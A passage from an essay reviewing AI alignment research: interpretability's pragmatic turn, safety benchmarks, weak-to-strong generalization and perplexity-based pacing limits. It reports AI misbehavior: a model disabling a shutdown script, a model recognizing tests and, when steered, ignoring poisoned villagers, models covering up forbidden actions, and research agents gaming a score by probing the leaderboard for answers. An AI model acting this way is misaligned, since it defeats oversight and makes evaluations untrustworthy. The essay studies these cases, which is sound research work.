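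The review gives no figure for agent foundations as a whole. The last five rows total 29 to 90 people, or fewer if anyone appears in more than one row. So for each person on these agendas, there are probably at least five adjusting the behavior of current models, which is what we would expect if Wentworth's story is right.

But these figures are rough guesses. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and qualified the figure of 500 with "in some sense." That one agenda has nearly as many people as the whole field does in the growth analysis, so the two sources must define the field differently. Many of the 500 train commercial models and might never have considered working on ELK. Their number reflects how much AI companies spend on making their products behave as intended, and doesn't necessarily mean that anyone left a harder problem.

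The method also favors easy problems. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, the reviewers used only public information and mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". Someone like Alice, who thinks about ELK for a year and publishes nothing, would probably not appear in the review. The count therefore exaggerates the drift by an unknown amount.

It is also a snapshot, so it can't show drift. The figures could look the same whether people abandoned hard problems or as many as ever work on them while newcomers go elsewhere. They also predate AISI's grants and the founding of Resolution, which hopes to have 40 to 80 staff by 2028. Resolution's hiring alone could double the number of people in the last five rows. Meanwhile, researchers in interpretability, the field's other large research program, have changed their goal.

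The five problem statements also can't show whether such statements steer researchers toward the right problems. The researchers who wrote them wanted to persuade people, and most of these researchers were already working on the problems they recommended. Nobody recorded what the ELK entrants would have done that winter without a prize, or which students read MIRI's agenda and chose another subject. Whether the recommended problems are the right ones depends on how AI systems much more capable than people will behave.

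AISI could answer the narrower question of whether funding a problem changes what people work on. It turned down 41 of its 101 shortlisted proposals after full review, so it could compare applicants who just missed a grant with those who just got one. Within a few years, it could see how many in each group were still working on alignment.

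## Alignment: interpretability's change of goal

Interpretability researchers try to explain an AI model's behavior from its internal workings. For several years, many of them shared the very hard goal of understanding neural networks completely. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared the task to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. They hoped this would explain the safety problems of current models and perhaps let people anticipate those of future ones, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

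Two of the leading teams have since stopped treating this as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change on 1 December 2025 and Anthropic's on 3 December 2026, and both published their reasons.

### Untangling a network

A language model represents the text it is reading as long lists of numbers, called *activations*. The obvious way to study them is one neuron at a time, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers rated the neurons of a small language model on a scale up to 14. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not even guess what it did.

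The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents "dog" as (1, 0), "car" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "music" as (−0.5, −0.87). A text about a dog in a car produces the sum of the dog and car patterns, (0.5, 0.87). Neither number identifies the concepts by itself, but anyone who knew the three patterns could work out which concepts were present.

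Researchers don't know the patterns in a real network, so they train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to find them:

1. The autoencoder takes a list of activations *x* and computes a strength *zᵢ* for each of many candidate patterns, called features. It sets negative strengths to zero.
2. It multiplies each feature's pattern by its strength and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction *x̂* of the original activations.
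3. Training adjusts the patterns and the rule for computing strengths to make ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*Σ*zᵢ* as small as possible. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once.

People then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and try to name the feature. One standard autoencoder for Google's small model Gemma 2 uses about 65,000 features to represent activations of 2,304 numbers. Some designs allow only 50 or 100 features to be active at a time.

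### A score that was easy to improve

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations more accurately when it is allowed more active features. In the example with two neurons, one feature can account for at most a quarter of the squared length of (0.5, 0.87), while "dog" and "car" together reproduce it exactly. Researchers therefore compared the accuracy of autoencoders at the same number of active features.

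They often measured accuracy by putting the reconstruction back into the model. Suppose the model's prediction error is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 without a layer's activations, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction in their place. The autoencoder has recovered 95% of what the layer contributes.

This score made it easier for newcomers to get started. A student could download a free model, change the penalty on active features and soon see whether the score improved. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes a field that advanced through many such small comparisons, with later work building on whichever variant did best.

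But a score of 95% was hard to interpret. In 2024, when Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with an autoencoder's reconstructions of them, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The part that an autoencoder misses may therefore include much of what makes a large model better than a smaller one.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024) contains an earlier warning. The team had trained autoencoders on small networks that read handwritten digits. If such a network had a definite set of features, the error might fall quickly until the autoencoder had found them all, then level off. The researchers hoped to see this pattern but did not. To get a low error, they needed either about as many features as there were pictures or many active features for each picture. The features looked meaningful, but they might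 only have been groups of similar pictures. The team had the same doubt about its work on language models.

### What DeepMind learned from practical tests

DeepMind's interpretability team worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that the team found designs with better scores but learned little about whether autoencoders could make a model's activations readable. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what to conclude from an error that was smaller but not zero.

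The team learned much more by using autoencoders for practical tasks. One task was building *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations to detect something, such as a harmful request. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activations and may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. The team predicted that a probe limited to a few readable autoencoder features would do better on unfamiliar examples, but it mostly didn't. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on 113 datasets, including cases with few or mislabeled examples, and also found no consistent advantage for autoencoders.

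Another task was *unlearning*, removing dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. If an autoencoder had found the right features, suppressing those for the dangerous knowledge should have worked well, but the results were also poor.

Autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. They helped researchers discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and that models sometimes plan ahead. DeepMind's team concluded that someone who already knows what to look for should collect examples of it and use a simpler method. The team cut back its work on autoencoders because the benefits did not seem to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

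Other researchers also found that the old score was a poor guide to usefulness. *SAEBench* (2025), which introduced a set of practical tests, found that one family of designs separated features much better, although its reconstructions were slightly worse. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) compared autoencoders that preserved a model's predictions about equally well and found large differences on several of these tests.

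The new tests had problems too. One starts with a classifier that learned to recognize doctors from texts in which every doctor is a man. The test removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin found that at standard settings, this score fell during training for two of four autoencoders, as if training made them worse. Chanin also built artificial activations from known features, so that the autoencoders could be checked against the right answer. When the test removed many features from these activations, better autoencoders tended to score lower. On several of the tests, the highest-scoring of four similar designs changed each time Chanin repeated the training with different random numbers.

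The most reliable test in Chanin's audit used probes on the 113 datasets. It could distinguish very different designs, but not reliably the small variations that researchers usually compare. Replacing a bad proxy with several practical tests therefore helped, but not enough to guide most design decisions.

### A North Star and a proxy task

Nanda and colleagues recommend starting from a *North Star*, a goal that matters for making advanced AI go well. Researchers usually can't test it directly because it concerns future models, so they choose a *proxy task* that they can measure on today's models. Before starting, they should ask whether success on the task would make them believe they had moved closer to the North Star, and choose another task if it would not. Craig Boutilier put much the same question to the designers of the pronoun test in 2012.

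Reconstruction error fails this check because the team could not name a goal that reducing it would help reach. A better proxy is a game in which one group trains a model to have a hidden goal and another group, which doesn't know the goal, tries to discover it. This is close to what interpretability is for, since the investigators have to find out something about the model that its builders have concealed.

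Researchers may also begin with an open question instead of a task. They should then set a time limit, often about two weeks, and when it ends, look for a task on which their findings help. If they find none, they may extend the limit once.

The team also advises trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems and learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations, and found that the model was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When the researchers made clear that shutdown did, the model always complied.

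A proxy task is still open to Goodhart's law. For example, a lie detector may do very well on a test because the model writes "I should lie now" before each lie. The detector would miss a model that lies without writing this first.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognized

The post's main example came from Anthropic, and Nanda used it again the next day to open a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behavior, which place a model in an invented situation where it is tempted to do something wrong. The measured rate of misalignment was 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing that these situations were tests.

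Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for patterns in the model's activations that went with this recognition. One simple way to find such a pattern is to average the activations on prompts that look like tests and subtract the average on ordinary prompts. The researchers then subtracted the patterns from the activations while the model worked, a technique called *steering*. This partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, and it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

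Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the company's safety report on the model, describes one test in which the model managed a mine whose runoff was poisoning villages downstream. Normally it replied that this looked like a test and refused to take part. When the researchers suppressed a feature for fake or suspicious content, it kept maximizing production after learning that 47 people had come to a clinic with acute poisoning.

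The 8% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use, because steering puts it in a state it would not otherwise reach and the situations were invented. The case also does not show that the model had only learned to pass tests. In all of these experiments it behaved at least about as well as Anthropic's earlier models, so part of the improvement was probably real. Nanda and colleagues describe the model as deliberately choosing the ethical action to pass. Anthropic is more cautious and notes that recognizing a test might remind the model of its principles. The features were also only weak predictors of which of 1,000 unsteered responses would be misaligned.

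The case still supports the pragmatic approach. Researchers partly repaired a test that had stopped measuring what people cared about, and they did so without fully explaining how the model worked. Despite the effort put into autoencoders, they did no better at this than simpler steering.

The repair did not last. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on the model's behavior.

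### Anthropic's update

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models into understandable components and describe how these work together. The team now favors research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have done harm by attacking real people's computers and have tried to cover up forbidden actions, so companies need investigators who can find out why. Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult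 to produce, while translating activations into ordinary language is going well. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, though they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defense.

Lindsey's team still does some basic research on how models think and how they generalize from their training, but it no longer insists on working up from the smallest components. It gave up the same target as DeepMind's team but relies less on proxy tasks. According to Nanda and colleagues, it usually explores an odd behavior freely until it understands what is going on, and uses a measurable task mainly to check the result at the end.

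### Three objections

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on DeepMind's post that people who choose projects by their expected impact will miss the most important discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would produce benefits within ten years. Ngo thought DeepMind's approach was more principled than much other safety research. He was more worried that new researchers would give up on understanding intelligence without learning that others had once tried.

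Nanda and colleagues grant that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to continue it. But they think researchers already favor it because it is enjoyable, so the next person to join should probably do something more practical. They add that the hard part is knowing which difficult idea deserves years of work. Someone who stops after two weeks to reassess can still decide to continue.

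This reply is reasonable for one team, but it is harder to accept now that both laboratories have turned toward near-term uses. The simulations of research communities suggested that a field does better when some members ignore the currently favored approach, so more now depends on people elsewhere who still pursue complete understanding.

Dan Hendrycks made almost the opposite complaint. He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety because he was skeptical of it. He called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture that deferred too much to a few admired researchers. In a 2025 essay he argued that large networks may be too complex to compress into an explanation a person could follow.

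Hendrycks was right that progress would be slow, but that does not show that the whole effort was a mistake. While trying to reverse-engineer networks, researchers developed many of the skills and tools that the two teams now use on practical problems. Researchers might have developed these sooner by starting with practical problems, but nobody can check this.

The third objection, raised in June 2026 by a reviewer of DeepMind's post, is that the post does not explain how anyone would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the North Star. Nanda and colleagues tell researchers to look regularly for ways the proxy could diverge from the North Star and to try the task on different data, but they don't say who should do this, how often, or what result should make a team drop the task.

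In the Sonnet 4.5 case, a score of exactly 0% was suspicious enough for people to investigate, but they might have taken a fall from 8% to 3% for ordinary progress. Chanin's audit partly addresses this problem, since anyone can check whether a score rises with training, stays the same on repeat tests, and agrees with the truth in an artificial case. But a lie detector that catches only announced lies could pass the first two checks, and it would fail the third only if someone had thought to include unannounced lies.

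### What the results of 2026 favor

The best new evidence for the pragmatic side comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). In its method, one copy of a language model turns activations into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The better the rebuilt activations match the originals, the more information the description must have carried.

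Training therefore rewards reconstruction, as it does for sparse autoencoders, but the researchers also judged the method by what it helped people find. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model took a situation to be a test but didn't say so. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents using the method did better than agents using other methods.

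yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, uses the same method as a warning. Nobody can trace which part of the activations led to which part of the description, and the describing model may add things that aren't there. yogesh argues that work on a model's internals should answer two separate questions, whether people learned something about the model and whether a safety measure improved. When a field rewards both, the second tends to crowd out the first because it is easier to see. The Anthropic researchers checked their main findings with independent methods, which reduces the risk of invented descriptions but does not explain how the model works.

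The older goal also gained support in 2026, from the startup Goodfire. Cammarata, who had studied single neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, re-examined the evidence that had persuaded people that networks are tangled. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share. When Cammarata retrained the old image model with ordinary design improvements but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

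Cammarata then looked at language models. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. When a neuron seems to have several jobs, they have often developed from a single one. For example, a neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that pair.

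If this is right, the mistake was more in the framing than in the target. Researchers who believed in superposition thought they had to untangle a network before they could study it. They then competed to untangle it more accurately, but their score could not show whether untangling was necessary. Cammarata's result also came from months of looking at neurons without a proxy task, much as Ngo would have predicted.

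But Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the claim little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Even if researchers could read a network's individual neurons, they might not understand how millions of them work together.

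Goodfire followed with more systematic tests in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are active in few situations, have short descriptions and fire predictably. According to testingthewaters, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. This figure has the same weakness as the autoencoder score, since the missing part may be small but important. testingthewaters also wants to see results on nonsense text, attempts to trick a model and patterns a model has to learn on the spot, because interpretability was supposed to help with unexpected behavior.

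The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

So far the pragmatic side has the stronger results, because its tools have helped people audit models that companies were about to release. Goodfire has given reason to think the older goal may be closer than it looked, but has not yet shown that readable neurons make models safer. Researchers could use the hidden-goal game to compare the two approaches directly. They would give one group of investigators descriptions of a model's neurons and another group written translations of its activations, and both groups would try to discover the goal its builders had hidden.

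## Alignment: safety benchmarks and other scores

DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on reconstruction error because the team could not name a safety goal that the score served. Many other safety benchmarks have an obvious goal, such as honesty or fairness, but a model may score higher on them only because it has become more capable in general. Its developer can then present an ordinary improvement as a safety advance. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice and measures how far existing benchmarks allow it. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, had earlier urged safety researchers to choose problems on which they could measure progress.

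### One capability score and many safety scores

Ren and colleagues first needed a single number for each model's general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that those with more widely spread scores would not dominate. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation in the scores. The large model Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 on it, and a tiny version of Alibaba's Qwen scored −7.56.

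For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by safety and by capability and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, near 0 if unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on safety. The correlation is 90%, so the capability ranking alone almost predicts the safety ranking.

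For comparison, American students' math scores on two college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at about 82%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40% low.

Two popular tests of alignment with human preferences were well above that. MT-Bench has a language model grade answers to 80 questions that require more than one turn of conversation. Its scores had a correlation of 78.7% with capability and 79.8% with the amount of computing used in training. In Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its scores had a correlation of 62.1% with capability and 61.5% with training computation. These figures describe the models of early 2024, but the correlations arose because people prefer answers from a more capable assistant, which is still true.

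A safety score can also reward capability, as happens with some scores for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, where lower is better. The second model scores better only because it is more accurate. The study found that Brier scores correlated strongly with capability, while a measure of calibration error alone did so only weakly.

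More capable models scored worse on some other safety benchmarks. One of these tests how little a model knows about making weapons, and more capable models know more about most things. Ren and colleagues found it hard to guess in advance which benchmarks would correlate with capability, and they want designers of new safety benchmarks to publish that correlation.

### Whether a link with capability matters

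A property can depend on capability and still matter for safety. A medical assistant that misreads fewer doses is safer for patients, whatever the cause of the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents, but they argue that safety researchers add little by working on a property that companies will improve anyway by training larger models. Similarly, a scientist adds little by racing to a result that a rival will have within a month.

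That argument depends on the link continuing. In the sharp left turn Soares expects, a property that has improved with capability so far could stop improving when it matters most. Ren and colleagues reply that if such failures persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks do not capture them. Both sides could be right, in which case researchers would need different benchmarks for the same property.

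A correlation across models also doesn't show what caused the scores. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, and that alone would make the two rankings agree. This probably doesn't fully explain the MT-Bench result, because its correlation with capability was still 64.2% among base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. Some of the best base models outscored many chat models. The figures are also imprecise. With 26 models, a correlation of 62% is compatible with a true value from about 30% to 80%.

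A low correlation does not prove quality either, as Ren and colleagues point out. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero. A score can also be distinct from capability and still measure the wrong people's wishes. Chatbot Arena counts users' votes, but LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system may serve its users or its developer well at the expense of others it affects.

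In 2025 Ren and other researchers from the same group published MASK, a benchmark that tries to measure honesty separately from knowledge. It uses a model's answer to a neutral question as a measure of what the model believes, then puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to answer differently. A model that contradicts its earlier answer is scored as lying, while one that repeats a mistaken answer is scored as wrong but honest. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest, so a developer could not improve this score just by training a bigger model.

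A safety benchmark that has a low correlation with capability can become more correlated later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score on Anthropic's tests for misbehavior partly because it had become better at recognizing tests. If more capable models are generally better at recognizing tests, their safety scores will rise with capability even on benchmarks that had a low correlation in 2024. Researchers therefore have to keep measuring the correlation as models change.

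### Weak teachers and strong students

Another score is meant to capture a problem that people don't face yet, supervising AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted to study this before such systems existed, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a stronger model in place of the superhuman system.

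The weak model first learns a task from correct answers. It then labels new examples, with some mistakes, and the strong model trains on those labels. For comparison, another copy of the strong model trains on correct answers, which shows how well it could do with a perfect teacher. The score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's result − weak teacher's result) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher's result)

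Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of the questions right, and the strong model gets 80% after training on correct answers. If the strong model instead trains on the weak teacher's answers and gets 75%, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75. A model that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0.

The student can beat its teacher because it has already learned a lot from training on text. The labels mainly indicate which task to do. If the teacher's mistakes look random, the simplest pattern that fits the labels may be the correct one. When Burns and colleagues had a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervise GPT-4 on language tasks, the best method brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5. Results were much worse when the task was to predict which answer people would prefer.

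*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on how well such a student can do. The student is limited mainly by the teacher's accuracy and calibration and by what the training rewards. If it trains too long on the weak labels, it begins to learn their mistakes.

The experiment differs from human supervision of a superhuman model in some important ways. A superhuman model will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4's training data also included people's solutions to tasks like the ones in the experiment, which may make the experiment too easy, since nobody has written down solutions to problems beyond human ability. The experiment also doesn't include a student model that deliberately behaves well only while someone is checking.

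Calculating the score also requires correct answers, which the experimenters hold back for marking but people supervising a superhuman system would not have. ARC's stolen-diamond problem has the same difficulty. Burns and colleagues could measure how often a method produces the better outcome in cases they could check, but someone would still have to decide whether to trust the method in cases they could not check.

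PGR can also exaggerate small differences. If the teacher gets 78% and the ceiling is 80%, one extra percentage point for the student raises its PGR by 0.5. A high PGR is therefore impressive only when the gap was large.

### What AI agents did with the score

PGR is one of the few scores in alignment research that a computer can calculate without human judgment, which makes it a natural target for automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, wrote the code, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They had no access to the correct answers but could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR.

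They used two small models from Alibaba, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The main task was to pick which of two replies people had preferred. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. After five more days, or 800 hours of combined work, the nine agents reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

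One method with a PGR of 0.93 began with the signal that Burns had looked for inside language models in 2022, which is consistent across a statement and its negation. The agent used this signal to check each label from the weak teacher. It gave more weight to examples where the signal and the label agreed, and very little to the rest.

The agents made faster progress and got a higher final score when Wen and colleagues assigned each of them a different, loosely described direction. Without assigned directions, they soon crowded into a few approaches, such as having the strong model learn from its own answers. This matches the simulations of research communities that copied too quickly. But in early trials, progress was much slower when the team assigned detailed ideas instead, partly because many ideas that sounded good failed in practice.

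The agents also exploited the scoring in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On a task of marking solutions to math problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak teacher.
- On a similar task with computer programs, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which ones worked. One also sorted the programs by which AI model had written them, because some models were right more often.
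- Agents repeated training with many random starting points, kept whichever version scored best, and used it to train the next one.
- Agents changed their answer to one test question, left the others alone and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. They used this on the five questions they were least sure of.

The last trick is a more direct version of the leaderboard attack that Blum and Hardt described in 2015. When the researchers blocked one trick, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

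Wen and colleagues chose the preference task for the main experiment because it was harder to exploit than the other two. But the agents could check their scores on the test as often as they wanted, so their methods would probably score below 0.97 on fresh examples. The comparison with people is also rough, since the two researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours.

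A better test is whether the methods work on tasks the agents never tried to improve on. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to the math and programming tasks, changing only the methods' settings. The best method beat the human baseline on both. The other worked on math but failed on programming, probably because it depended on the strong model's first guesses, which were poor there. The team also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, but the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that their way of getting judgments from the model was too crude, and they had not yet tried richer ways.

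Most of the increase in PGR was therefore not an advance a company could use right away, although at least one idea was more than a trick for a single dataset. Testing on less familiar examples of the same task didn't reliably expose the tricks, because some patterns in the math and programming data also appeared in the harder test questions. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in this kind of research is shifting from inventing methods to designing scores. If thousands of agents can pursue any score for a few dollars an hour, a field will find a proxy's flaws much sooner, but it will also waste more work on a bad proxy unless someone checks whether the results carry over.

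### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using a score for another purpose, to decide when companies should stop making models more capable until safety work catches up. The proposal is based on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

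log-perplexity = −(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*) / *N*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. For example, if a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most techniques for building AI systems only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. He published the company's own measurements alongside this argument. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only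 after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with the limits changing over time. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before exceeding each limit. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, takes this to mean that there would be no limits at all.

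Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. Benchmarks stop being useful within months, but a model can almost always predict text a little better. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss, and it can reveal a change early. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's figures for 13 models, log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. However, the test text came from OpenAI's own code, and the company has said the sample was small.

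Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls the measure an excellent research tool, publishes Anthropic's own figures and offers to work on shared measures. But he points out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models get rewards for good results on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. According to Lorica's summary of the reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

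OpenAI's models are the best evidence that perplexity misses much of what a model can do. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same perplexity, but Lorica notes that they scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capabilities. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference in perplexity even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed most of the progress of those years.

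In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated this gap for models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a strict limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies that could no longer improve perplexity would also put more effort into everything else.

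Companies could also game the measure by making a model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z. A developer could also have a model reserve a tenth of its probability for a meaningless token, then remove that token later. This would raise the model's log-perplexity by about 0.105, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An auditor who saw the code would catch both tricks, but it is less clear what would count as cheating if a company changed how it divides text into tokens or trained its models to predict something else.

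Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, though they prefer other ways to slow development. They think that obvious cheating would be discovered and that companies could improve the rules over time. They see the limit's omission of reinforcement learning as a reason to add further limits, not to reject this one. They worry more about discoveries that companies make but can't use while the limit is in force, because anyone who broke the agreement could then catch up very quickly. Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure ignores later training and that companies' figures are hard to compare. He and Kaplan therefore disagree less about the measure's faults than about how much a limit should rely on it.

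A company could not tell from a lower limit or a better measure of capability when its safeguards were good enough to continue, so someone still has to choose a milestone. If the milestone were a safety benchmark whose scores rise with capability, a company could reach it by training the model that the limit was supposed to delay. A PGR threshold would also be a poor milestone, since agents have already raised PGR without solving the problem. Requiring investigators to find hidden goals in deliberately misaligned models would probably be safer, because a more capable model may also be better at hiding its goals.
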